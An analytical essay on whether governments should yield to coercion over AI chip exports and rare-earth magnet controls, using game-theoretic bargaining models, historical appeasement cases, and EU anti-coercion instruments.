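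If the first group is right, *p* is steep or has a jump. A modest transfer of chips at the wrong moment could then do lasting damage, and a government might sensibly accept a serious rupture to avoid it. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith argues that compute is likely to be decisive because advanced AI increasingly benefits from scale. He says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

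So far, a large advantage in compute seems to have produced only a small lead in AI. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on IFP's October study, the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training AI, yet the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. IFP partly attributes the small gap to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The gap is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if American companies managed to prevent distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might together widen the lag to nine months. That would still be a small lead if AI improves gradually, but it could matter a great deal if AI starts to build its own successors.

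Power also depends on more than having the best model. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to human-level AI. But it argues that China is more concerned with several other races, such as making models efficient and getting people to use them. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compared the G7 and its partners with China layer by layer. They found the G7 and its partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, China dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, and the two sides level in AI models.

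These other strengths also explain how China can coerce the United States at all. In compute alone it is far behind, with perhaps a seventh of the combined total in 2027 if Washington does not tighten enforcement. In the steep version of Fearon's model, a side that far behind would lose ground. China's leverage comes mainly from magnets, and American chips do little to change its control over them. As long as that is so, *p* responds only weakly to compute, and demands backed by magnets should meet firmer resistance at some point. Full self-improvement is what could most plausibly change this.

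### Whether selling chips keeps the buyer dependent

Huang's side also has a more direct answer to the argument that concessions strengthen the coercer. A Chinese company that builds its business on American chips has more to lose from a break with the United States, so selling to it could give Washington leverage. In Fearon's terms, the coercer's share would go up while its chance of winning a fight went down. Tight controls would give up this leverage and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

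Some evidence supports this. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that the controls helped convince Chinese officials and firms that they had to become self-sufficient, and that Huawei gained most from the resulting demand. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. But China still depends heavily on American-designed chips, which are expected to supply about 65% of its compute in 2027.

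IFP replies that chip sales would do little to slow self-reliance, because Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand. Nvidia's sales would add to China's compute without taking much business from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* supports the premise about Chinese supply. Even on very generous assumptions about production, Huawei's output would equal only about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by computing power. Rhodium adds that Beijing is already trying to do without American chips and expects it to continue. If so, selling chips might keep China dependent for a few years while Beijing worked to end that dependence.

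Dependence on American hardware may not help American AI companies either. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the American advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

### Chips age, and rentals can end

The argument is weaker for compute than for territory because chips, unlike land, lose value as newer ones arrive. IFP forecasts that a batch equal to a million H100s would make up about 22% of China's compute at the end of 2026 but only about 11% a year later. A coercer would have to obtain more chips every year to maintain the same advantage, so repeated demands may be a sign that an earlier gain is wearing off. But chips lose their value more slowly than Nvidia's release schedule suggests. IFP calculates that Chinese developers with Hopper chips, the generation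 that includes the H200, could match American training clusters built with the newer Blackwell chips at about 50% extra cost, which Beijing would probably help to pay.

The other difference is that a government can cut off rented compute. The November 2026 restrictions suggest that this can hurt developers. The Chinese developer Zhipu had difficulty with a model it had planned to release that month, 정 reported, and its rival Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it lost its overseas compute. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, began cutting off long conversations with non-paying users to save computing power, though its shortage may have had causes other than the restrictions.

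Taking compute back can hurt the side that does it. Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, and a developer from the United Arab Emirates cancelled a land purchase in Malaysia. A company that has trained a model on rented chips also keeps the model after a cut-off. But being able to cut off compute gives Washington a power that no state has over land it has ceded. Rhodium's transactional scenario would preserve that power by routing Chinese customers through American cloud companies, whereas a licence to export chips gives it up once the chips are delivered.

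## The case that yielding can be safe or wise

The argument from reputation assumes that a target that refuses one demand can refuse the next just as well. But a government may use up much of its stock of magnets holding out the first time. When Treisman added this kind of depletion to his benchmark model with two challengers, he found that refusing the first demand brought on the second and yielding prevented it, the reverse of the benchmark result.

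### When refusing uses up the means to refuse

In the benchmark, a strong target keeps the full value of its control, *t*, each time it refuses. Treisman then changes the model so that a strong target that refuses twice keeps only *t*/*a*, where *a* > 1 measures how much the first refusal weakened it. In the earlier example, *t* = 10, enduring a threat does harm of *k* = 6, and two challengers each see a 70% chance that the target is strong. If *a* = 2, a second refusal would save only 5 and bring harm of 6, so even a strong target that refused the first demand yields to the second. The second challenger knows this and makes its demand. If the target yields the first time, however, a strong one would still gain 4 by refusing the second demand. The second challenger then holds back, because 70% is above the 62.5% at which a demand stops being worthwhile.

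| Response to the first demand | Second challenger | Strong target's total | Weak target's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Makes a demand, and the target yields | 4 | −6 |
| Yield | Holds back | 10 | 10 |

Strong and weak targets both do better by yielding to the first challenger. Because both yield, the concession doesn't make the target look weak, and the second challenger still sees a 70% chance that the target is strong. The precedent effect is negative in this case because a second demand is certain after a refusal and never comes after a concession. The target still loses the first control, because the first challenger can predict that it will yield.

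Treisman calls this outcome an appeasement equilibrium. In a deterrence equilibrium, by contrast, even a weak target would refuse the first demand, and the second challenger would hold back. If *b* is the challengers' initial belief that the target is strong, deterrence requires

*ak* ≤ *t* ≤ *akb*/(*a* − *b*),

while appeasement requires *t* to lie between *k* and the smaller of 2*ak* and *kb*/(1 − *b*).

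With *a* = 2, no value of *t* meets the condition for deterrence. With a milder *a* = 1.2, both deterrence and appeasement are possible when the control is worth between 7.2 and about 10.1, and which one occurs depends on what the parties expect of each other. Between 6 and 7.2, only appeasement is possible, because a weakened target would not fight a second time for the control. Between 10.1 and 14, a weak target might still refuse some of the time, but this would not reliably deter the second challenger, which would rather fight a weakened target than accept a control that harms it so much. In a version where the target chooses how strict its controls are, only appeasement remains possible when fighting would badly damage the target and the second challenger also has a lot to lose.

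The result for high stakes relies on the second challenger taking an unexpected refusal as a sign of weakness, which Treisman grants might seem unreasonable. If challengers took it as a sign of strength, the result at *a* = 1.2 would hold only from 6 to 7.2. At *a* = 2 it holds over the whole range from 6 to 14 either way, so the argument is most secure where one refusal would do the target serious damage.

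A concession therefore reveals less about a government's resolve when refusing would have done it more harm. Treisman argues that leaving Vietnam would have revealed little about American resolve, because the war had become so expensive that almost any rational government would have left. By the same logic, a government that gives up an older chip when its car plants are days from closing reveals less than one that does so with ample stocks. Treisman also finds that a target has more reason to yield to the first challenger when the second is more willing to fight, because it will need the resources it has saved. A target with limited means should also ask less, from the start, of challengers that have little to lose. A government might, for example, write looser chip controls for a state that could easily withstand a rupture, in which case no threat would occur and nobody would record a concession.

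The argument for yielding to save resources fails where fighting makes the target stronger. Treisman thinks this is rare in war, but a magnet embargo gives the target a reason to build its own supply. Western governments have committed billions of dollars to doing so since April 2025, according to Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026). Refusing may leave a target weaker for a few years but stronger after that, so yielding to save resources makes the most sense when the next demand is likely to come soon.

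It also matters who makes that demand. In Treisman's model, the target yields to one state to deter another. In the magnet case, the next demand would probably come from Beijing again, which would have the conceded chips by then. The model leaves out this gain in strength. Treisman does suggest that yielding even to a state with unlimited ambitions can help a target last longer if each demand is limited, but he accepts that this only postpones the fight.

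### Britain's concessions and Spain's wars

Treisman illustrates the model with two empires. Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, over a Central American canal a few years later, and over Alaska's border with Canada after President Theodore Roosevelt sent cavalry there in 1902. The stakes were low for Britain, and a war so far away would have been expensive. British leaders also worried more about France and Russia, whose combined battle fleets nearly matched the Royal Navy. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and the French backed down, although by the chain-store logic Britain's retreat over Venezuela should have encouraged them.

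Spain under Philip IV did the reverse. His ministers thought that a loss of prestige anywhere would bring down the whole monarchy, so they fought in Bohemia, Italy and the Netherlands. The Italian campaigns diverted money from the Dutch front, where Spanish funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch responded by capturing the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupying part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Spain could not deter revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

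These cases show that a state can concede without attracting imitators and can fight repeatedly without deterring challengers, but they do not show how often either happens. Treisman chose them to illustrate his argument and says they are not a test of it. Spain also suffered plague, drought and economic depression, and it might have faced even more challengers had it yielded more. In the British case, the Venezuelan retreat is the only one France could certainly have learned from, because the canal dispute ran into 1899 and the Alaskan dispute came later.

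The United States, meanwhile, made three demands of Britain in about seven years and got its way each time. Treisman cites a study that found no evidence that British concessions on one matter led to harsher American demands on another. Still, because the United States made repeated demands, the case is more reassuring about whether other states will imitate a coercer than about whether the coercer itself will demand more.

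Treisman extends his account to the 1930s, when Britain had to choose between defending its Asian empire and deterring Germany. But *When states appease* finds that Neville Chamberlain also had strong electoral reasons to spend at home, so the evidence supports more than one explanation. A government short of votes for rearmament may look just like one saving its resources for a second challenger.

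### Whether the coercer will be satisfied

A target may also yield because the coercer might want only one thing. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a declining state that does not know how much a rising state wants. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight, and do so early, because it is growing weaker. Waiting weakens it further but may reveal the rising state's aims. In Powell's model, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

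Suppose that the target would lose 10 units from a rupture today, 2 from the concession itself, and 13 from a rupture after the concession, because the coercer would have grown stronger. A target that yields then loses 2 if the coercer stops and 15 if the coercer returns and the target fights. Yielding is the better choice if the coercer is at least 38% likely to stop. If the concession strengthens the coercer so much that the loss from a later rupture would be 20, that likelihood must be at least 60%.

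A coercer with unlimited aims can pause after each gain, so a year without new demands is little evidence that its aims are limited. With chips, even a coercer with the limited aim of staying one generation behind will make new demands whenever Nvidia releases something new. How close each demand comes to the frontier is therefore a better sign of a coercer's aims than whether it asks again.

In *Appeasement* (2001), Hirshleifer proposed that yielding may work if aggression is an inferior good, something people buy less of as they grow richer. A coercer made richer by a concession would then want less conflict. Treisman objects that this argument, like Powell's, concerns a single coercer and leaves out onlookers, who may still see the concession as weakness.

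Two experiments suggest how people respond to being paid off. Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Transfers Reduce but Do Not Eliminate Conflict*, had 72 pairs of people play 15 rounds of a contest between an attacker and a defender. Each had 30 units of money and could spend some of it on the fight. An attacker who spent more than the defender took whatever the defender had left. In half the pairs, the defender could first give the attacker some money. This option cut spending on conflict by about a third and left both sides richer, although attackers won just as often.

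The payments themselves had mixed effects. Of the 23 attackers who received any, 11 became less aggressive and 12 became more so. Attackers won about 31% of rounds without a payment and 48% of rounds with one. This difference may exaggerate the harm, since defenders chose when to pay and may have done so when they most feared an attack. In the second experiment, attackers said in advance how they would respond to each possible payment. A payment of 5 units raised their average spending on attack from 10.6 to 11.8. Spending fell sharply only once the payment reached 15, half of what the defender had, probably because the defender then had so little left for defence that a small attack would be enough. Attackers who scored as selfish on a separate test exploited small payments more than generous attackers did.

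The results count against the idea that a small gift will generally satisfy a coercer, although strangers playing online for a few pounds are a poor stand-in for governments. Even where concessions keep the peace, they may not end the demands. *The slippery slope of concession* (Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine, 2009) shows that a likely loser can always avoid a wasteful fight by making a series of small concessions if both sides are equally patient and have the same information. In Fearon's model, the target also avoids a fight but may lose everything.

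### Whether a concession can be a sign of strength

*When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) goes furthest in arguing against Pericles. In its model, a challenger may make a small attack, which can serve as a probe, and then a larger one. The target announces beforehand which attacks it will punish, but it can secretly go back on this at some loss to itself. Some challengers make the small attack whatever the target does. The "sincere" ones then stop, while the "hard" ones go on to the larger attack. Ordinary challengers attack only if they expect to gain.

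Suppose that 20 of every 100 challengers are committed, and that half of those are sincere and half are hard. An ordinary challenger would gain 0.5 from the small attack and 1 from the large one. If the target ignores small attacks but is certain to impose a penalty of 1.5 for a large one, an ordinary challenger has nothing to gain and never starts. The target suffers 20 small attacks that it could not have prevented, and has to punish only the 10 hard challengers. If it punished small attacks instead, it would have to punish all 20 committed challengers. A target whose threat to punish large attacks is believable therefore does better to let the small attack pass.

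Levine and Ohanian call the early concession a signal of strength, which is a little misleading. Strong and weak targets both make it, so the challenger cannot tell from the concession alone which kind it faces. The commitment to punish later is the deterrent, and it works only if the target would lose a lot by breaking it.

If a target loses little by not carrying out its threat to punish, and punishing would do enough harm to a weak target, the best strategy may be to punish a small attack only when strong. A strong target punishes to prove its strength. A weak one lets the small attack pass and then suffers a large one, so yielding does reveal weakness. But the challenger makes the small attack every time, which means the target's threats have already failed to prevent it.

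Whether a government can safely yield on chips depends on how hard it is for that government to abandon its announced limits. Washington's shift from denying chips to bargaining over them suggests that its limits are easy to abandon, and that a concession on an older chip could well encourage a bigger demand. A limit that only Congress could lift would be harder to abandon, so a government with such a limit could concede small matters more safely.

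The historical cases do little to settle whether yielding can be safe. Levine and Ohanian treat Turkey as sincere because it invaded Cyprus in 1974 and then stopped, and Hitler and Putin as hard because they went further. These labels depend on what happened afterwards, so they would not have helped anyone decide at the time whether to yield. They also assume in their model that the first gain does not strengthen the challenger for the second attack, which was untrue of Germany in 1938.

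### Giving up an old chip to buy time

A target that expects the coercer to return may still yield to gain time to prepare. Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders in the 1930s understood the Nazi threat but thought the balance of power had already turned against them by 1936, so they made concessions to delay war until they had rearmed.

Germany used the time better than Britain. Pischedda (2022), in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, reports that between 1934 and 1939 Germany's share of the great powers' combined capabilities rose from 14% to 24%, while Britain's rose from 9.5% to 13%. In the eleven months after October 1938, the number of German military aircraft increased by 179% and the number of British ones by 91%. The takeover of Czechoslovakia also gave Germany large stocks of arms and a thriving arms industry. Pischedda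 blames competition neglect, meaning that British leaders considered whether Britain would be stronger in a year but paid too little attention to whether it would be stronger relative to Germany.

A government that is short of rare earths and gives up an older chip faces the same test. Suppose that a magnet cut-off today would cost it 100, and that it yields now but will refuse a new demand that is certain to come in four years. If its supply projects finish on time, a cut-off then might cost only 25, so the delay saves 75. If the projects run late and a cut-off would still cost 80, the delay saves 20.

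The harm done by the chips has to be less than this saving. Suppose that one batch does 20 of harm in its first year and half as much in each following year. That is roughly how fast the Institute for Progress expects a batch's share of China's compute to shrink. The total then depends on the form of the concession:

| What the target concedes | Harm over four years |
|---|---|
| One batch | 37.5 |
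| An equal batch of the same chip every year | 65 |
| A batch every year, with newer chips each time so that it starts at 20 | 122.5 |

If the projects are on time, giving up one batch of chips is worthwhile, and granting a standing licence for the same chip is barely worthwhile. A licence that expands to cover newer chips does more harm than the cut-off it was meant to avoid. If the projects are late, none of the three concessions is worth making. The figures are invented, but they show why the age of the chip matters less than whether the permission is renewed and upgraded.

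Current estimates for rare earths are closer to the late case for most countries. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to rise by 50% by 2035. Even with planned expansions, existing sites outside China would meet about 50% of that demand in mining, 25% in refining and well under 20% in magnets. The magnet shortfall would be more than 120% of what these countries use now. Filling the gap would take about $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining, according to the trade news service Industrial Info's report on the IEA study.

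The United States may do much better. Vinachem's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025), which reprints a Reuters analysis, estimates that it will meet about 95% of its demand by 2030 if every project stays on schedule. That would make a four-year delay valuable. But the estimate covers only four of the 17 rare earths, and China would still dominate the processing of the heavy ones, which its April 2025 licences cover. A government need not replace every magnet, since a stockpile for its most important factories would reduce the damage from a cut-off. Still, the IEA estimates that China's suspended rules could jeopardise $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China if they took full effect.

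Beijing would be using the same four years to reduce its own dependence. Its chip factories are also far from meeting domestic demand, so neither side can expect to be independent soon. But Rhodium Group's scenarios showed that if Chinese chip production expands quickly, the United States would have a much smaller lead in compute by 2030, even with strict enforcement. American pressure would then weaken just as American magnet supply improved, and the margin of 37.5 left after one batch could easily disappear.

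A coercer can also obstruct the target's preparations. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies reports that in June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list, including the owner of the only rare earth mine in the United States and a rare earth processor (BOFIT, 2026). New plants are vulnerable to such controls because processing equipment is hard to find outside China.

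The target also does not decide how much time it gains by yielding. Beijing first suspended its October 2025 rules for a year, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. A four-year project would need 24 extensions of that length, and a coercer that sees the project advancing has reason to make its next demand before the project opens.

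## Deterrence by resistance and conditional deterrence

On the third view, whether a target yields matters less than how it yields or refuses. Resistance and conditional concessions both deter further coercion by lowering what the coercer expects to gain from another demand.

### The coercer's calculation

Let *v* be what the coercer gains if the target yields, *c* what the coercer loses by carrying out its threat after a refusal, and *r* the chance that the target refuses. Making the threat pays only if

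(1 − *r*)*v* − *rc* > 0, or *r* < *v*/(*v* + *c*).

With *v* = 10 and *c* = 5, a coercer breaks even on average if it expects the target to refuse two-thirds of the time. It gains 2.5 on average if it expects refusal half the time, and loses 2 if it expects refusal 80% of the time. A target can therefore deter threats without refusing every one of them.

The formula assumes that the coercer always carries out its threat when the target refuses. If it can quietly drop the threat instead, it risks little by making it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat may also benefit the coercer by making its later threats more credible. If that benefit is worth 3, the net loss from carrying out the threat falls from 5 to 2, and the break-even point rises to 83%. The essay still predicts that carrying out threats will harm the coercer's standing more often than it helps.

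Stockpiles raise *r*. Suppose a government values a chip control at 20 and would lose 30 from a magnet cut-off, so it yields. If it had enough magnets in store to halve the damage, it would lose only 15 by refusing, and would refuse. But because *r* is the coercer's estimate, a secret stockpile helps the government endure a cut-off without discouraging the threat.

Other suppliers have the same effect, and threats encourage firms to look for them. In a model by Clayton and colleagues, firms that expect to be cut off move production home in advance, which weakens any later threat. An offer of aid causes much less of this, because a firm is no worse off than before if the aid never comes.

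The coercer can respond to preparation by asking for less. A government that would lose 15 from a cut-off will still give up something worth 14 to avoid it, so preparation tends to shrink demands before it ends them.

Retaliation works on *c*. To deter a threat that would bring the coercer 10, the cost of carrying it out must be at least 10(1 − *r*)/*r*:

| Chance that the target refuses | Cost needed to deter the threat |
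|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 40 |
| 5% | 190 |

A target that nearly always yields gets almost no protection from promising to retaliate if a threat is carried out, because the coercer rarely has to carry it out. Retaliation would help such a target only if the target retaliated against the demand itself.

### Denial or punishment

*Deny, Deflect, Deter* (Reynolds and Goodman 2023), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes the best-known argument for working on *r*. It examines eight countries that China had put under economic pressure since 2010. The pressure did not significantly damage any of the eight economies as a whole, and seldom achieved Beijing's immediate aim. Mongolia mostly gave in, apologising for a visit by the Dalai Lama and promising he would not return. Australia held out when China restricted its wine and beef, and moved closer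 to the United States. South Korea promised to limit certain military activities, but its next government said it would not keep the promise.

Reynolds and Goodman conclude that Washington should deter such pressure by denial rather than answer it in kind. The United States would help vulnerable countries find their weak points and new markets in advance, then compensate them quickly if China acts. This promise is more credible than a threat to retaliate, because Washington can keep it without harming its own firms. A proportionate response would be too weak to change China's mind, since China had kept the damage small, and Beijing would not believe a threat of anything much larger. The smaller country would also suffer most if China hit back.

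The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. China's rare earth licensing has since stopped some car production, so a proportionate response would no longer be small. Relief is also harder to provide. A government can compensate a winemaker for lost customers, but money can't quickly replace a magnet that only Chinese factories make. The eight cases also include only those in which China acted. A government that gave way after a private warning would not be among them, so the sample probably makes coercion look less effective than it is. Reynolds and Goodman think China's conduct deters other countries from crossing it, though they could not measure how much.

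Victor Cha, a political scientist, argues for punishing coercion, provided that targets do it together. In his proposal for "collective resilience", countries that China has pressured would promise to respond to pressure on any one of them by jointly withholding goods that China buys mainly from them. Suppose that the coercer gains *v* = 10 if the target yields and already loses 5 by carrying out a threat, and that each country that retaliates adds 4 to that loss. Retaliation by one country lowers the break-even chance of refusal from 67% to 53%, while retaliation by three together lowers it to 37%.

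But each member would have to accept losses in someone else's dispute, and could often profit by staying out. When China blocked Australian coal, American coal exports to China rose. If Beijing expects partners to stay out, it will count only the target's own 4.

### The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has tried to solve this problem by law. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument allows joint countermeasures, including limits on access to licences and intellectual property rights, once the EU has examined the pressure and tried to persuade the other country to stop. The European Commission decides whether to open an examination. A qualified majority of member governments, at least 15 of the 27, must then agree that coercion is taking place.

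That vote is the main obstacle, according to *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (2026), written by Lukas Schaupp for the Global Trade Policy Observatory. Schaupp's team collected 27 public episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. Even the broadest episode directly affected only seven members, and 12 members appeared in none. Governments with nothing at stake must therefore vote to name a coercer that might then target them. Schaupp would let the Commission make the finding of coercion, which imposes no penalty on the other country, and leave governments in control of any countermeasures.

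On 9 December 2026 the Commission proposed another instrument, ReadyEU, for "rapid enforcement and deterrence". It could restrict foreign investment as well as trade, according to the Danish newspaper report *Ny EU-pakke skal styrke forsyningskæder og handelsværktøjer* (2026). China Money Network's *EU Targets China Dependencies With New Trade and Economic Security Package* (2026) explains that the Commission could act unless a qualified majority objected, whereas the existing instrument requires a qualified majority in favour. If ten governments favoured a response, ten opposed it and seven abstained, a finding under the existing instrument would fail, but a response under ReadyEU would go ahead. Leaving aside a separate test based on population, a coercer can now block the EU by keeping 13 governments from voting yes, while under ReadyEU it would have to persuade 15 to vote no.

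Member governments still have to approve the proposal, and they may well demand more say. A month before the Commission published it, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argued that the EU already had a powerful enough instrument against coercion but lacked the will to use it. They may be right, but the voting rule affects how much political will the EU needs, because a nervous government can abstain more easily than it can vote for a confrontation.

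### When refusal cannot deter

All of this assumes that carrying out the threat leaves the coercer worse off. If the coercer gains from it, *c* is negative and the break-even point is above 100%, so the coercer would make the threat even if it knew the target would refuse.

American chip controls meant as denial are of this kind. Jake Sullivan said in a September 2022 speech, which Pottinger quotes in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. China could not have prevented such controls by showing that it would never give in. It could have done so only by offering Washington something worth more than the lead. Its stockpiles and new factories would have reduced the harm to China without removing Washington's motive.

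Motives are often mixed, as they are for China's rare earth controls. Beijing justifies the controls by the metals' military uses, which would be a reason to keep them whatever other countries did. But Pottinger quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that foreign dependence on Chinese supply chains should form a "powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability". Each cut-off puts that dependence at risk, because it gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. Refusal therefore has a better chance of working against controls used for deterrence than against controls kept for military reasons.

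Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, also wants to use chips as a deterrent. If China still relied on imported chips, its leaders would have to consider the risk of losing them when deciding whether to attack Taiwan. He would therefore let most chip exports continue and concentrate on restricting the machines and parts China could use to build its own chip industry. This shows a conflict within American policy, because Washington can't threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds to preserve its lead.

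### Why a threat needs a promise to stop

Schelling's point that a threat needs an assurance also has a simple formula. Let *h* be the harm threatened and *k* the cost of complying. The target believes with probability *t* that the coercer will carry out the threat if it refuses, and with probability *s* that the coercer will spare it if it complies. Refusing then costs *th* on average, while complying costs *k* + (1 − *s*)*h*. The target yields only if

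*k* < (*t* + *s* − 1)*h*.

The threat and the promise count equally. With *h* = 10, *t* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.8, the target will give up as much as 5. Suppose the coercer becomes more powerful, so that *t* rises to 0.9, but the target also becomes more afraid that the coercer will come back, so that *s* falls to 0.5. The most the target will give up then drops to 4, even though the threat is more believable.

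In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested whether people reason this way. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, others that the United States did. Each respondent also read either that China had kept to an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or that it had later pressed Vietnam for more.

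On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.40 and lowered belief in China's promise of restraint by 0.18. A record of keeping the bargain raised belief in the promise by 0.34, left belief in the threat unchanged, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Chinese superiority also reduced resistance, because in this scenario it raised belief in the threat more than it lowered belief in the promise.

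These effects are modest, and they come from members of the public considering a hypothetical dispute over islands. The researchers argue that officials should care at least as much as the public about what follows a concession, because officials think further ahead, but they did not test officials directly. Their interpretation bears on Pericles's warning, because they think targets often refuse expecting further demands whatever they do, rather than hoping to prevent them. They also suspect that promises matter most when the next dispute would resemble the present one, as it usually would with chips.

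Pauly studied the problem in the Iranian nuclear negotiations in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), and added South Africa, Iraq and Libya in a book, *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Pauly used government archives, interviews with negotiators and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. The book describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more credible make the promise to stop less credible. It finds that targets usually gave way after the promise, not the threat, became more credible.

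Target states doubted the promise that they would escape punishment if they complied, for three reasons. First, a coercer may attach the same punishment to several demands. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear programme while sanctions also punished apartheid. Second, someone else may be able to inflict the punishment, as Israel could on Iran. Third, a concession may reveal something that leads to new demands, which is why Iraq admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. To reassure Libya about this third risk, Washington and London showed it intelligence they already had about its suppliers.

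Pauly's most striking example of failed coercion is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's concluding chapter, recounts that Japanese negotiators offered concessions in late August and President Franklin Roosevelt replied with two further conditions. In November, when the two sides were again close to a deal, he made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and went to war. A fanatical government might have gone to war anyway, as Pauly partly concedes.

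Threats sometimes work without assurances. *When Do Threats Work?*, the book's introduction, notes that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 without any reassurance because it feared an American attack, though it kept part of the programme going. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a formal model, finds that threats are useful in a wide range of disputes, while assurances are necessary only where war would otherwise follow. Even a promise that persuades the target may be worthless. Eight years after Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme, American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

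Each of Pauly's three doubts could apply to chips. If Beijing ties magnet licences to tariffs and Taiwan as well as to chip controls, a concession on chips may bring no relief. If a president relaxes a control, Congress may pass a stricter one. And a manufacturer that explains in a licence application why it needs a magnet shows Beijing where a shortage would hurt most.

### Concessions that can lapse

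Under conditional deterrence, what remains of an earlier concession becomes part of *c*, because the coercer can lose it by making a new demand.

Suppose Beijing is considering a demand worth 5 to it, and would lose 1 by carrying out the threat behind the demand. If Washington's last concession was a shipment of chips that has already arrived, Beijing does not risk losing the chips, and it gains on average from making the threat if the chance of refusal is below 83%. Suppose instead that Washington conceded a lease on compute in American data centres, which is still worth 9 to Beijing, and will end the lease if it refuses a new demand. Beijing would then lose 10 if the threat failed, so it gains on average only if the chance of refusal is below 33%.

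A fixed term weakens this protection over time. If the lease provides one unit a month for a year, the break-even point is 28% at the start but 63% after ten months, when only two units remain. The one-year truce between the United States and China has the same flaw. One remedy is to renew early, for example by adding a month to the lease each month as long as the coercer makes no new demand, so that it always has a year's worth to lose.

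An advantage of expiry dates over cancellation clauses is that the licence ends unless officials act. Officials who fear a magnet cut-off will find reasons to put off cancelling a licence. However, every renewal date gives the coercer a chance to bargain.

Either way, the target must be able to withstand the consequences. If Washington ends the lease, Beijing can stop exporting magnets, and a government without a stockpile may avoid that risk by deciding that Beijing's latest request was not a new demand. Conditional deterrence thus depends on some ability to resist. It also requires a clear definition of a new demand, or the coercer can avoid the penalty by salami tactics, making a series of demands that are each too small to trigger it.

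The target must also make a believable promise. If Congress might end the lease for reasons unrelated to Beijing's conduct, Beijing has less to lose by asking for more. Washington could reduce this doubt by linking one concession to one kind of demand and leaving the concession in place during disputes over other matters.

The two sides can also exchange concessions in instalments. Suppose that in each of 12 monthly rounds, each side hands over something worth 1 to itself and 2 to the other. A side that cheats in the first round keeps something worth 1 but gives up a net gain of 1 in each of the remaining 11 rounds. If they exchanged everything at once, a side that cheated would keep 12 and lose no later gains. As in the chain-store game, the bargain can still unravel from the last round, so it is safer not to agree in advance which round will be the last. Instalments do not work for some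 concessions. A chipmaking machine is useless in parts, and nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, once another party has copied them.

### Refusing some of the time

The coercer's inequality implies that a target can yield fairly often without making threats profitable. In *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, Samin turns this into a rule, based on an idea from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The target decides what split would be fair. If the other side demands more, the target accepts with a probability just low enough that the other side would have done better, on average, by asking for the fair share.

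Suppose a coercer and its target are dividing 100, and the coercer claims 70 when a fair share is 50. The target should yield less than 50/70, or about 71%, of the time. If it yields 71% of the time, the coercer gets 49.7 on average, slightly less than the fair 50. The target still gets 30 in most cases, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing. The target should refuse larger claims more often, so it should refuse a claim of 90 at least 44% of the time.

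This calculation assumes that both sides get nothing after a refusal. If the coercer would also lose *c* in a rupture, the limit becomes (50 + *c*)/(70 + *c*), which is 80% when *c* = 30. In Samin's version of chicken, the fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, a driver who forces the other to swerve gets 5, and a driver who crashes loses 100. The target can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the bully worse off than a fair driver. When the coercer has no fair claim to anything, the rule reduces to the inequality at the start of this section. With *v* = 10 and *c* = 5, the target should yield no more than a third of the time.

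One reader of the essay objected that the rule does not apply when the party making the threat would gain from carrying it out. A borrower who ignores a repossession warning, on the principle of not rewarding threats, loses the house. Samin agreed. Another reader saw no reason why the target should be the one to commit itself. A coercer could equally commit to pressing its demand whatever the target's policy, and then neither side would back down.

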